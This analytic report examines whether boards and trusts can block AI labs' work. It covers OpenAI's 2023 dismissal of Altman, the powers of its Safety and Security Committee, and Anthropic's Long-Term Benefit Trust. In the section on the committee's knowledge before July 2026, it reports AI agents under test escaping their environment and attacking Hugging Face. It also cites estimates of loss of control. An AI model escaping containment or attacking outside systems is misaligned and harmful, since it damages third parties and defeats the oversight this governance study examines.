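Nothing the former directors have since made public contradicts the point that no particular model or training run prompted the vote. Toner testified that there was no single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her phrase "a pattern of behavior", by which she meant Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Altman denied at the trial that he had tried to deceive the board. In an email written two days after the dismissal and later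 used as trial evidence, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, attributed the dismissal to Sutskever's growing disagreements with Altman. He gave this as Microsoft's best understanding. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reprints the email's opening.

The closest link to safety is a dispute about a pre-release review. Murati testified that Altman was not telling the truth when he told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that checked models before release, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Sutskever's memo has a section on what appears to be the same episode, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo. But he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed that. Even by Murati's account, the episode concerned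 the release of a finished model, not its training.

Safety mattered to the directors indirectly. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. On the Sunday evening, Altman asked whether the board wanted OpenAI's intellectual property to go to Anthropic, and Murati summed up the board's position as "Just not your hand on agi". A board that has to rely on the chief executive for its knowledge of the models has good reason to treat his dishonesty as a safety problem, even when it knows of no dangerous model. The dismissal was therefore about whether the board could trust Altman, not about stopping or slowing any research.

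### Where the review and the directors part

The disagreement is over how serious Altman's conduct was. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation*, 2024). At the trial, a former director who had voted for the dismissal spoke of a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, 2026). Both positions can be true, because a board may have the right to dismiss someone without being obliged to, and the former directors thought this was a case for using that right.

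The two sides agree more about procedure. The reviewers found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience. These findings are hard to reconcile with the board's statement, which claimed a "deliberative review process", although the reviewers accepted the statement as accurate.

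Both accounts come from interested parties. The review's overseers owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and the employees' letter had asked for Taylor by name. Sutskever had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but could not judge the investigation. He too had interests, since he still held a financial stake in OpenAI and assumed the company was paying his lawyers. The finding that safety was not the reason for Altman's removal deserves more confidence than the other findings, because the directors who had most to gain from contradicting it have not done so.

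### Why the dismissal did not last

One explanation is that the board never had real authority over the company, because its staff and capital could leave. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reports that Nadella openly backed Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, and Altman expected the new laboratory there to have the computing power and intellectual property. If the staff had left, the directors would have kept a legal entity, a brand and a set of contracts. Murati, who has since left to found her own company, said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back.

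The weakness of this explanation is that nobody had to carry out the threat. Signing a letter alongside nine in ten of your colleagues is easier than resigning, starting again at Microsoft and giving up shares in OpenAI. If the board had held out for another week, many of the signatories might have stayed. The revolt was also not certain from the start. Sutskever, who knew the employees far better than the outside directors did, had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Murati's own choice mattered a great deal. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out without realising that the outcome depended on her.

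A second explanation is that the directors carried out the dismissal badly. They gave the public one sentence of reasons and no examples, which left employees to guess. They appointed an interim chief executive who wanted her predecessor back, then replaced her after two days with an outsider. They did not warn Microsoft. The reviewers concluded that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* that trial witnesses accused the board of following bad legal advice, while outside experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

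Yet the directors had a reason for most of these choices. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have made the discussions disappear, a slower process with notice to Microsoft and interviews across the company might have ended before the vote. The four directors would have lost their majority if one of them had changed their mind. Better preparation might have won over more of the staff, but each additional person told would have made a leak more likely. Better preparation also would not have changed Microsoft's interest in keeping the research going, or the employees' interest in the value of their shares.

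The third explanation is that the structure worked, and the directors used a power that was theirs and then decided that the consequences were too severe. No court or shareholder overruled them, and the law let them stay in office and keep Shear as chief executive even if every employee left. On Sunday they seemed ready to do that, but by Tuesday they had agreed to a settlement. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, and that at that point its destruction would "definitely" not have served the mission. He later voted to reinstate Altman. Toner had argued the opposite about the mission. She also said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

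It is hard to call this a success of the design, because the directors could have destroyed OpenAI without stopping its research. If the staff had gone to Microsoft with the computing power and knowledge they needed, they would have built similar models under a company with no nonprofit board. The directors' refusal to accept that outcome may have been the right judgement about the mission rather than a lack of courage.

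The second explanation best accounts for the speed and scale of the collapse, since a board that loses its own interim chief executive within two days has made avoidable mistakes. Whether better preparation would have saved the dismissal depends on the first explanation, and nobody can now test that. But the first explanation matters most for whether a board can stop research. As long as Microsoft was ready to hire the whole workforce, even a well-prepared board could have controlled only what happened inside OpenAI.

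The episode left the people who had wanted more caution worse off. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter argue that the directors achieved the opposite of what they intended. Altman still runs OpenAI, prominent safety researchers have gone, and all the directors who voted against him have left the board except D'Angelo, who stayed through the settlement. Fried and Reiter also note that when Sutskever and Murati later founded companies, neither set up a guardian body. Both had seen at OpenAI how one could fail, though founders who want control have other reasons not to create one.

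### Which conditions failed

The first condition of a credible block held for a dismissal, because the board could put the chief executive's position on its own agenda without waiting for anyone to bring it the decision. The condition would not have held for a training run, because directors who had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter could not count on hearing of a run before it started.

The second condition, that the body learns enough in time, was only partly met. The directors had enough evidence to convince themselves, but most of it came through one executive, and they had not checked much of it. They also had no case they were willing to show to 700 people. Their vote depended on two insiders who chose to talk to them.

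The third condition held until the pressure became intense. All four directors were willing to refuse on Thursday and still were on Sunday, although they had spent part of the weekend discussing Altman's return. Sutskever gave way on Monday. Financial independence does not explain the difference between him and the outside directors. They held no equity but also settled, and Sutskever, who did hold equity, testified that he had not worried about losing it.

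The fourth condition clearly failed. The interim chief executive apparently rehired Altman after the board had dismissed him, the staff threatened to leave, and the most important supplier offered to employ them. The fifth failed as a result. Nobody had the legal power to replace the directors, but the employees demanded that they resign, and three of the four did. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer pressed Altman at the trial about conditions for his return that included a new board vetted with Nadella's approval.

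The failure of each condition made the next failure more likely. The weak evidence made it harder to win over staff, the staff's revolt made the directors less willing to hold out, and their change of mind allowed others to replace them.

### From dismissing a chief executive to refusing a run

One dismissal is weak evidence about how often guardian bodies prevail, but it shows that a clear legal right to decide is not enough. OpenAI's directors had about as strong a right as a private body can have, and they lost within five days. The episode also shows that employees can undo a board's decision without any vote if a rich partner is willing to hire them.

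A board that refused to allow a training run might meet less resistance than OpenAI's board did when it dismissed Altman. He was a popular leader and the public face of the company, and his removal affected every employee at once. Blocking one run would directly affect fewer people and leave the chief executive in his job. Some staff might agree with the decision, particularly those who had tested earlier models and reported the danger. The board could also point to test results, if it had them, whereas in 2023 it asked employees to accept a charge of dishonesty without giving examples.

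In other respects, a board would find it harder to enforce a ban on a training run than the firing of Altman. Everyone could see whether he was chief executive, but engineers could resume a forbidden run without an open revolt like the one in 2023, so the directors might not know they were losing. A partner with its own computing power could also offer to host the run, much as Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff.

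The crisis affects what executives expect to happen if they defy the board, and a board's ability to credibly block a training run depends on those expectations. Before November 2023, a chief executive at OpenAI could only guess at the consequences of defiance and might have held back out of caution. Since then he has had a precedent in which the board gave way. A board that meant to refuse a run would also now know to talk to the people who allocate computing power before it voted. We don't know whether staff would have rebelled over a training run, because the board never asked them to give one up, or what would have happened if the directors had held out.

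## A power to halt releases: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

After the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI's new directors formed a board committee to oversee safety. They set up this Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024 and chose Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, to chair it. Altman was a member at first but stepped down the same year, which observers saw as a step towards independence (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). On 15 September 2024 all the nonprofit's directors signed a document granting the committee its powers, which OpenAI had still not published two years later.

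### How the committee survived the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the committee with little to oversee. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), signed by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, compares this plan with the eventual outcome. It points out that under the December plan the nonprofit would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder.

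Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's plans in October 2024. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervise charities in their states, and under pressure from them OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep its nonprofit in control. In return for 20 commitments, the two offices did not object to OpenAI's recapitalisation, which took effect on 28 October 2025 and gave all owners the same kind of ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. Microsoft holds around 27%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*.

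The Foundation has less formal authority than the board that dismissed Altman, which governed everything OpenAI did. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, oversees safety and security through the committee, and must give written approval for a short list of corporate changes, such as a sale of the company or a new mission. The company's own board controls the rest.

### What the committee may require

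OpenAI set out the committee's powers in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same terms. The committee oversees and reviews OpenAI's safety and security processes "with respect to model development and deployment" and can require mitigation measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems".

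The committee can halt a release even when the model is within the risk thresholds OpenAI sets in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ranks dangerous capabilities and ties safeguards to each level. An executive therefore cannot overturn the committee's decision by showing that the model passed the framework's tests. Management writes the framework, so a committee that could only enforce it would depend on how strict management had chosen to be.

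The committee belongs to the Foundation, a separate corporation from the company that runs the business, and a committee of one corporation cannot normally give orders to another. OpenAI therefore agreed that the Foundation and the company would sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the company ignored a refusal, it would breach the contract, and the Foundation could also replace the company's directors.

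Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. The restructuring thus protected that authority from a plan that might have ended it, without strengthening it.

### Release and the training that comes before it

Suppose the committee votes to forbid a training run that management has planned. The committee's lawyers could argue that its oversight covers "development", and that developing a model includes training it. They could add that its approval right extends to company actions relating to safety and security, and that starting a run is such an action if staff suspect it will produce a dangerous model. On this reading, the words about halting a release are only an example of what the committee can do.

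Management's lawyers could reply that "up to and including" normally introduces the most severe measure available. Cancelling a training run is more severe than stopping a release, which leaves the company with a finished model, so a ban on training goes beyond the listed maximum. They could also argue that the committee reviews "processes and practices", which means the rules for training safely rather than the choice of which models to train. Finally, the approval right must be consistent with practice before the recapitalisation, and the only publicly known practice concerns releases. When Kolter described his committee's powers to O'Brien in November 2025, his example was a request to delay a release until the company had taken certain precautions.

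The 2024 document and the contract with the company might settle the question, but neither is public. Under the published terms, the committee can probably insist on changes to how OpenAI trains models, such as better monitoring or tighter security around a run, but a flat ban on a run would be open to challenge. OpenAI can stop training when it wants to, and it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. It is uncertain whether the committee could make it stop. That uncertainty by itself weakens the committee, because a chief executive with a respectable legal argument has less reason to expect the committee's refusal to stand.

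OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop developing a model further once it reaches a critical level of capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research. A committee that reviews safety practices could demand that the company keep this commitment, but an internal group of staff, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether a model has reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that a second policy, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, omits the commitment.

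The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from the company's early years, goes further by promising that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The attorneys general made the for-profit company adopt the Charter as the principles for pursuing its mission. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, and Not For Private Gain concluded in 2025 that it would have to be there to bind the company. OpenAI has not explained who would decide that another project was close enough, or whether the committee could raise the question.

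### Directors who may consider only the mission

Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The provision relies on a section of Delaware company law that lets a certificate of incorporation restrict a company's board.

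For example, if the safety staff wanted six more weeks to test a model and the delay would cost $2 billion in sales, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost revenue against the risk. OpenAI's directors and the committee's members must disregard the lost revenue and consider only whether the extra testing serves humanity.

Neither attorney general's document defines "safety and security". Under the memorandum, the duty covers everything the committee's members do in that role, so they cannot consider profit even if their work touches on commercial matters. But when a proposal goes to the company's directors without passing through the committee, somebody has to decide whether it concerns safety. Management could present the March run as an ordinary investment in research, and the directors could then weigh the expected revenue as usual. Not For Private Gain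 criticizes the lack of an explicit restriction in other areas, such as lobbying, where profit might also conflict with the mission.

Even when the duty applies, directors must judge for themselves what the mission requires. In 2023, Sutskever and Toner both appealed to OpenAI's mission but disagreed about whether destroying the company could serve it. A director who believes that a careful laboratory should reach powerful AI before a careless one can approve a risky run in good conscience. Critics also say OpenAI has weakened the mission itself. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment marking the first anniversary of the agreement, accuses the company of dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. Jennings's office nonetheless describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of the technology.

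The mission can also give directors a financial reason to oppose a halt. The Foundation is a large shareholder in OpenAI and has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a halted release that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $20 billion. A director could sincerely count that loss as harm to humanity, because the Foundation would have less to spend on medical research.

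The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires average growth of about 17% a year. *Not For Private Gain* warns that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed and could bias the committee's decisions about releasing models.

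### Who can remove the directors

The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors through a special class of stock, Class N, and can also remove them. In the California Attorney General's memorandum, the word "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them. Other shareholders can also remove directors, under a provision of the certificate of incorporation that Not For Private Gain cites. Removal under that provision takes a two-thirds vote of the shareholders and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months.

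Such a vote would be hard to win against the Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the shares, so if votes follow share ownership, challengers would need about 90% of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds of the total. If Microsoft sided with the Foundation, they could not reach that threshold. The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so investors could force out a cautious director but not install one they preferred. Still, a director who expects investors to try may be slower to support a costly refusal.

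Shareholders have no vote over the Foundation's board, so they cannot dismiss anyone from the committee. They could remove a committee member who also sits on the company's board, but only from that board.

A separate rule protects the chief executive. In 2023, four of the six directors were enough to dismiss Altman. Under OpenAI's October 2025 bylaws, dismissal requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's directors who are not employees, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, which relays an analysis by the Columbia law professor David Schizer for the Musk trial. Nine people now appear to sit on both boards, and Altman is the only employee among them. If they make up the whole company board, six of the other eight would have to vote against him.

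The Foundation could get around this rule by replacing the directors who supported him. If its 11-member board decides by simple majority, six votes would be enough. But at least four of those votes would have to come from people who also sit on the company's board, and they would be removing their own colleagues.

### Two delays and no resistance

In his interview with O'Brien, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He had to answer under oath in May 2026, as a witness at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

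This is good evidence that the committee has a regular place in the release process. It reviews models before they go out and the company waits for its answer, so executives have not been bypassing it on releases. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on a TechCrunch article, describes the committee as having the final word on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

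Kolter's testimony is much weaker evidence that the committee could stop something management badly wanted. He gave no names, dates or reasons for the two delays. A company may agree to two more weeks of testing because its own safety staff want the same, or because a short wait is easier than a quarrel with the committee. Executives who accepted a delay might still resist a cancellation. The testimony also concerned releases, and nothing in the public account of it suggests that the committee has ever asked OpenAI to postpone a training run.

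The committee faced a harder decision over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designated as having critical cyber capabilities and began to release in September 2026. Not For Private Gain notes that the Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, still had no safeguards then for a model at the critical level. OpenAI had promised in August to add them. If the committee does have the final word, it presumably allowed the release. It may have insisted on strict conditions first, but neither the committee nor the company has described the committee's part in the decision.

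### What the committee knew before July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After an internal server crashed on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later, according to Not For Private Gain. Both decisions were about safety during development, which the committee is supposed to oversee. The only role OpenAI has described for the committee is overseeing the investigation that followed the attack.

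Management may not have hidden anything, since staff had not understood what the warning signs meant and so could not have reported the danger. The committee's review before release could not have helped, because the agents did their damage earlier, during a test.

The committee's right to information has a related weakness. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board as an observer, and he receives whatever the directors receive about AI safety and security. If executives do not tell the directors about a problem, Kolter will not learn of it through this arrangement either. OpenAI's old board learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, and an observer at its meetings would not have learned of it any sooner.

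The Foundation has another way to find out. Under the memorandum, the company must give it reasonable access to research, models and employees without charge. If the two sides disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could ask the company to assign it engineers who report incidents directly, or to show it the results of training runs still in progress. It is not publicly known whether the committee has done either.

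*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November 2026, OpenAI began letting outside evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They might notice problems that a part-time committee cannot, which could help the committee if it hears from them while a training run is still under way.

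### Part-time members and shared boards

Critics doubt that the committee is equipped to use its powers. Its members are part-time directors with other jobs who oversee a company with thousands of employees. In 2025 Not For Private Gain said it was unrealistic to expect them to do this alone and asked for full-time staff and outside experts. By September 2026 the group had found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help oversee the company, though it had hired people to run its grant programmes. The Foundation also had no chief executive.

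Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave testimony at the Musk trial that further supported the critics. He indicated that the nonprofit had no staff working on AI safety research, called it a "grantmaking organization", and said the for-profit company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This does not prove neglect, since a charity can oversee safety without doing research on it, but his description omits the oversight that the attorneys general had made a condition of the restructuring.

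A staff shortage matters more for training than for releases, because a planned run has no test results of its own and somebody has to work out what earlier models suggest about it. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four internal safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, which leaves the committee with fewer specialists to ask. But the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs, so the Foundation is partly responsible for any shortage.

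The critics also object to the overlap between the two boards. Nearly all the directors serve on both, so they are supposed to supervise the company on behalf of the mission while also running it. The memorandum requires these directors to take yearly training on the difference between their duties. Not For Private Gain argues that if they put the company first, the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors becomes almost meaningless.

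Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom the company added to both boards in July 2026, each run a firm that OpenAI presents as a customer on its website. Taylor's company, Sierra, is an official OpenAI partner. The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally hold equity in Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. D'Angelo also sits on the Safety and Security Committee, according to Inside Philanthropy.

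Some of these ties matter more than others in decisions about a training run. A bank that uses ChatGPT can switch to a competitor if OpenAI's next model is late, so its chief executive has only a modest interest in the decision. A director who owns shares in a supplier has a financial reason to favour growth, because the supplier gains when OpenAI uses more of what it sells. D'Angelo may well set that interest aside, since he was willing to vote against Altman in 2023. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the board itself judge whether an outside interest could compromise a director.

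### OpenAI's reply and the new member

KPBS (2025), carrying a CalMatters report, noted that OpenAI did not respond to questions about how it would preserve the Foundation's independence. According to Сизов, OpenAI also did not answer when TechCrunch asked in September 2026 what Kolter thought of its approach to safety after the summer's incidents. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents.

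On 9 September 2026, soon after the critics' report, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and it credited the attorneys general with strengthening the structure. It thus replied indirectly to the complaints about independence and expertise, but it did not mention staff.

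Christiano attends the company's board as a nonvoting observer, so he is the second Foundation director, after Kolter, without a seat on it. The attorneys general had required a second such director by late October 2026. The California text calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which might suggest that someone already on the Foundation's board should give up a seat at the company. Delaware's terms call only for two directors who sit on the nonprofit's board alone. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement, about six weeks early, but notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

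The committee had four members in November 2025, and all except Kolter sat on both boards. If none of them has left, Christiano is the fifth member, and the three with seats on the company's board could still outvote the two without.

Christiano is also an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He has agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that job, which limits the conflict of interest but also prevents him from taking part in the government's testing of the models he now oversees.

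Christiano seems more willing to refuse a release than a typical director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He listed slowing development among the steps companies could take by themselves.

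Christiano worries most about a danger that arises before release. He thinks AI systems may soon do AI research by themselves, each generation improving the next, and that this could produce superintelligent systems within months. OpenAI could run such a process on its own computers and release nothing. The committee's clearest power, to halt releases, would then not apply, and its newest member would have to rely on the disputed wording about development.

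Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard the committee has shown little so far, since the public knows of two delays but not which models they affected.

### The annual report and the planned listing

OpenAI agreed to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. The recapitalisation closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due about the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found no report in September, and there has been no public sign of one since.

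Even if the report arrives on time, it might reveal little about the committee. The memorandum requires evidence of progress towards the mission but does not list the committee's decisions among the report's required contents. OpenAI could meet the requirement by describing its medical grants and stating how many people use ChatGPT. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include how the committee learned of the summer's incidents, when it delayed or halted releases, which staff it has, and how OpenAI interprets "safety and security". That interpretation could show whether the approval right extends to training.

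OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. It filed the paperwork in June 2026 but now expects to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The company is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it had sought, and raised less than half of the $30 billion in new capital it wanted.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Its power to appoint directors comes from its Class N stock, which only its own board can decide to give up, and the company needs the Foundation's approval to create other shares that vote on electing directors. But selling new shares would probably shrink the Foundation's 26% stake. If it fell to 20%, the other shareholders would need about 83% of their own votes to remove a director, compared with 90% now. If the committee halted a major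 release, the share price would fall that day for public investors and for employees who hold stock, and in 2023 the employees' threat to leave did more to defeat the board than any vote could have.

The committee's approval right rests on a contract that the Foundation and the company could amend, so it is easier to change than the Foundation's stock rights. OpenAI must promptly send the California Attorney General any material amendment and give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The memorandum does not require his consent to an amendment, although removing the power to halt releases would contradict its terms. Nine of the 11 people who would approve an amendment for the Foundation also sit on the company's board.

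## A power to choose directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influence the company by choosing most of its directors. They have no power over any model comparable to that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can block a model's release. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it called it "a different kind of stockholder" and expected the board to keep making the most important decisions.

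The design relies on directors wanting to keep their seats. Directors chosen by people with no stake in the company can give weight to the public's interests without fearing that investors will replace them.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to stay out of ordinary business but to make sure that its leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against theft by foreign states, even if a competitor then reached the market first. A training run for a routine update is ordinary business, while one that might produce a dangerous model is the kind of event Anthropic had in mind. The trustees would need to know a good deal about a run to tell which it was.

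### From one seat in five to four in seven

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first investment round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the intervening time to look for legal weaknesses in the arrangement and for suitable members. After its third round, Series C, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock and gave all of it to the Trust.

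The Trust's power to elect directors grew in stages. According to Morley and colleagues, the Class T stock at first carried the right to elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised set amounts of money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years, however much the company had raised. Anthropic thought a young company worked best with few people to consult, and that the public would have more need of a check as the company's effects grew. The slow start also gave it time to correct mistakes in an untried structure.

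One of the milestones was $6 billion in total funds raised. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post by a writer who obtained the charter from the state of Delaware, quotes the clause. It takes effect only after the board determines that the company has raised that much, so the directors already in office had some control over when the Trust's power would grow.

The board now has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, works out who held them in early October 2026, before the company sold shares to the public. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had four seats, to which it had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and former White House official Chris Liddell. Anthropic did not announce Liddell as the Trust's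 choice, but no seat outside the Trust's four was left for him.

Jay Kreps resigned from the Trust's fourth board seat in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and more than four months later the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders. Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote, so Dario Amodei would have decided any question that split the board along those lines. The trustees had the right to choose a majority of the board throughout the summer, but while the seat was empty their directors could not outvote the others.

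### Choosing the people who choose

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation; Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano. Christiano, the group's AI alignment specialist, now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

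Shah still chairs the Trust. Its later members include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group on frontier models. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, Shah said the Trust needed people who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between countries.

Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues wanted trustees to reassess one another often. Short terms help the Trust drop a member who never reads the papers. They also require a trustee who wants to confront the company to keep the support of colleagues, who must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone.

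Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, sees this dependence on individuals as the main risk in the design. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help to preserve Anthropic's mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence. It could do both, since founders who care about safety would look for trustees who share their idea of it. Such trustees would be useful against an investor who wanted to cut corners, but less so if the founders' own judgement were wrong.

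The Class T share carries no economic rights, so the trustees lose no money if Anthropic's value falls. The 2023 announcement did not promise that the directors they elect would also have no financial stake. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions, but the directors elected by Anthropic's trustees do not have to. A director who voted to cancel a training run would have to count the lost revenue as a cost.

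Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The Trust's choice of directors partly supports him, since Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan all made their names in other fields. But a director doesn't need to be an AI researcher to ask whether a product is safe enough. Anthropic pointed out that Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Drug companies routinely abandon products after years of investment because a trial went badly, and few people in the software business have had to do that. Narasimhan may still lack the knowledge to tell, without help from staff, whether a forecast about an untrained model is sound.

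### Advance notice and the right to ask

The "protective provisions" attached to the Trust's Class T stock only require Anthropic to tell the trustees in advance about actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Press reports often describe the Trust as an oversight body, which may suggest that the trustees can forbid such actions. Anthropic may have added to the confusion in 2023 by using the phrase "protective provisions", which in venture capital usually means that a company needs its investors' consent to take certain steps.

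The charter that loops read gives two examples of actions that require notice to the trustees: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The notice presumably exists so that the trustees can ask their directors to stop something they dislike. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, describes the same division of roles, in which the Trust appoints directors and gives advice while the board sets strategy.

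The examples loops gives do not include starting a training run. Unless another clause covers it, the trustees would learn of the March run by asking or from a director.

An agreement with Anthropic lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense or effort that far outweighs the benefit. The trustees could request a quarterly list of planned training runs, along with any doubts the safety staff had recorded. Neither exception would give Anthropic an obvious reason to refuse. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board settles disputes about what the nonprofit needs to know. Morley and colleagues don't explain who would settle such a dispute at Anthropic.

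Narasimhan and Liddell may hear of a training run sooner, because in October they were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee. The Trust chose both directors and can remove them.

### The founders' share and the fourth seat

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Founder LLC holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which now covers the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. According to Libnanews, the voting weight of Founder LLC's Class F share adjusts if the company issues more stock, so the founders keep their majority however many shares Anthropic sells.

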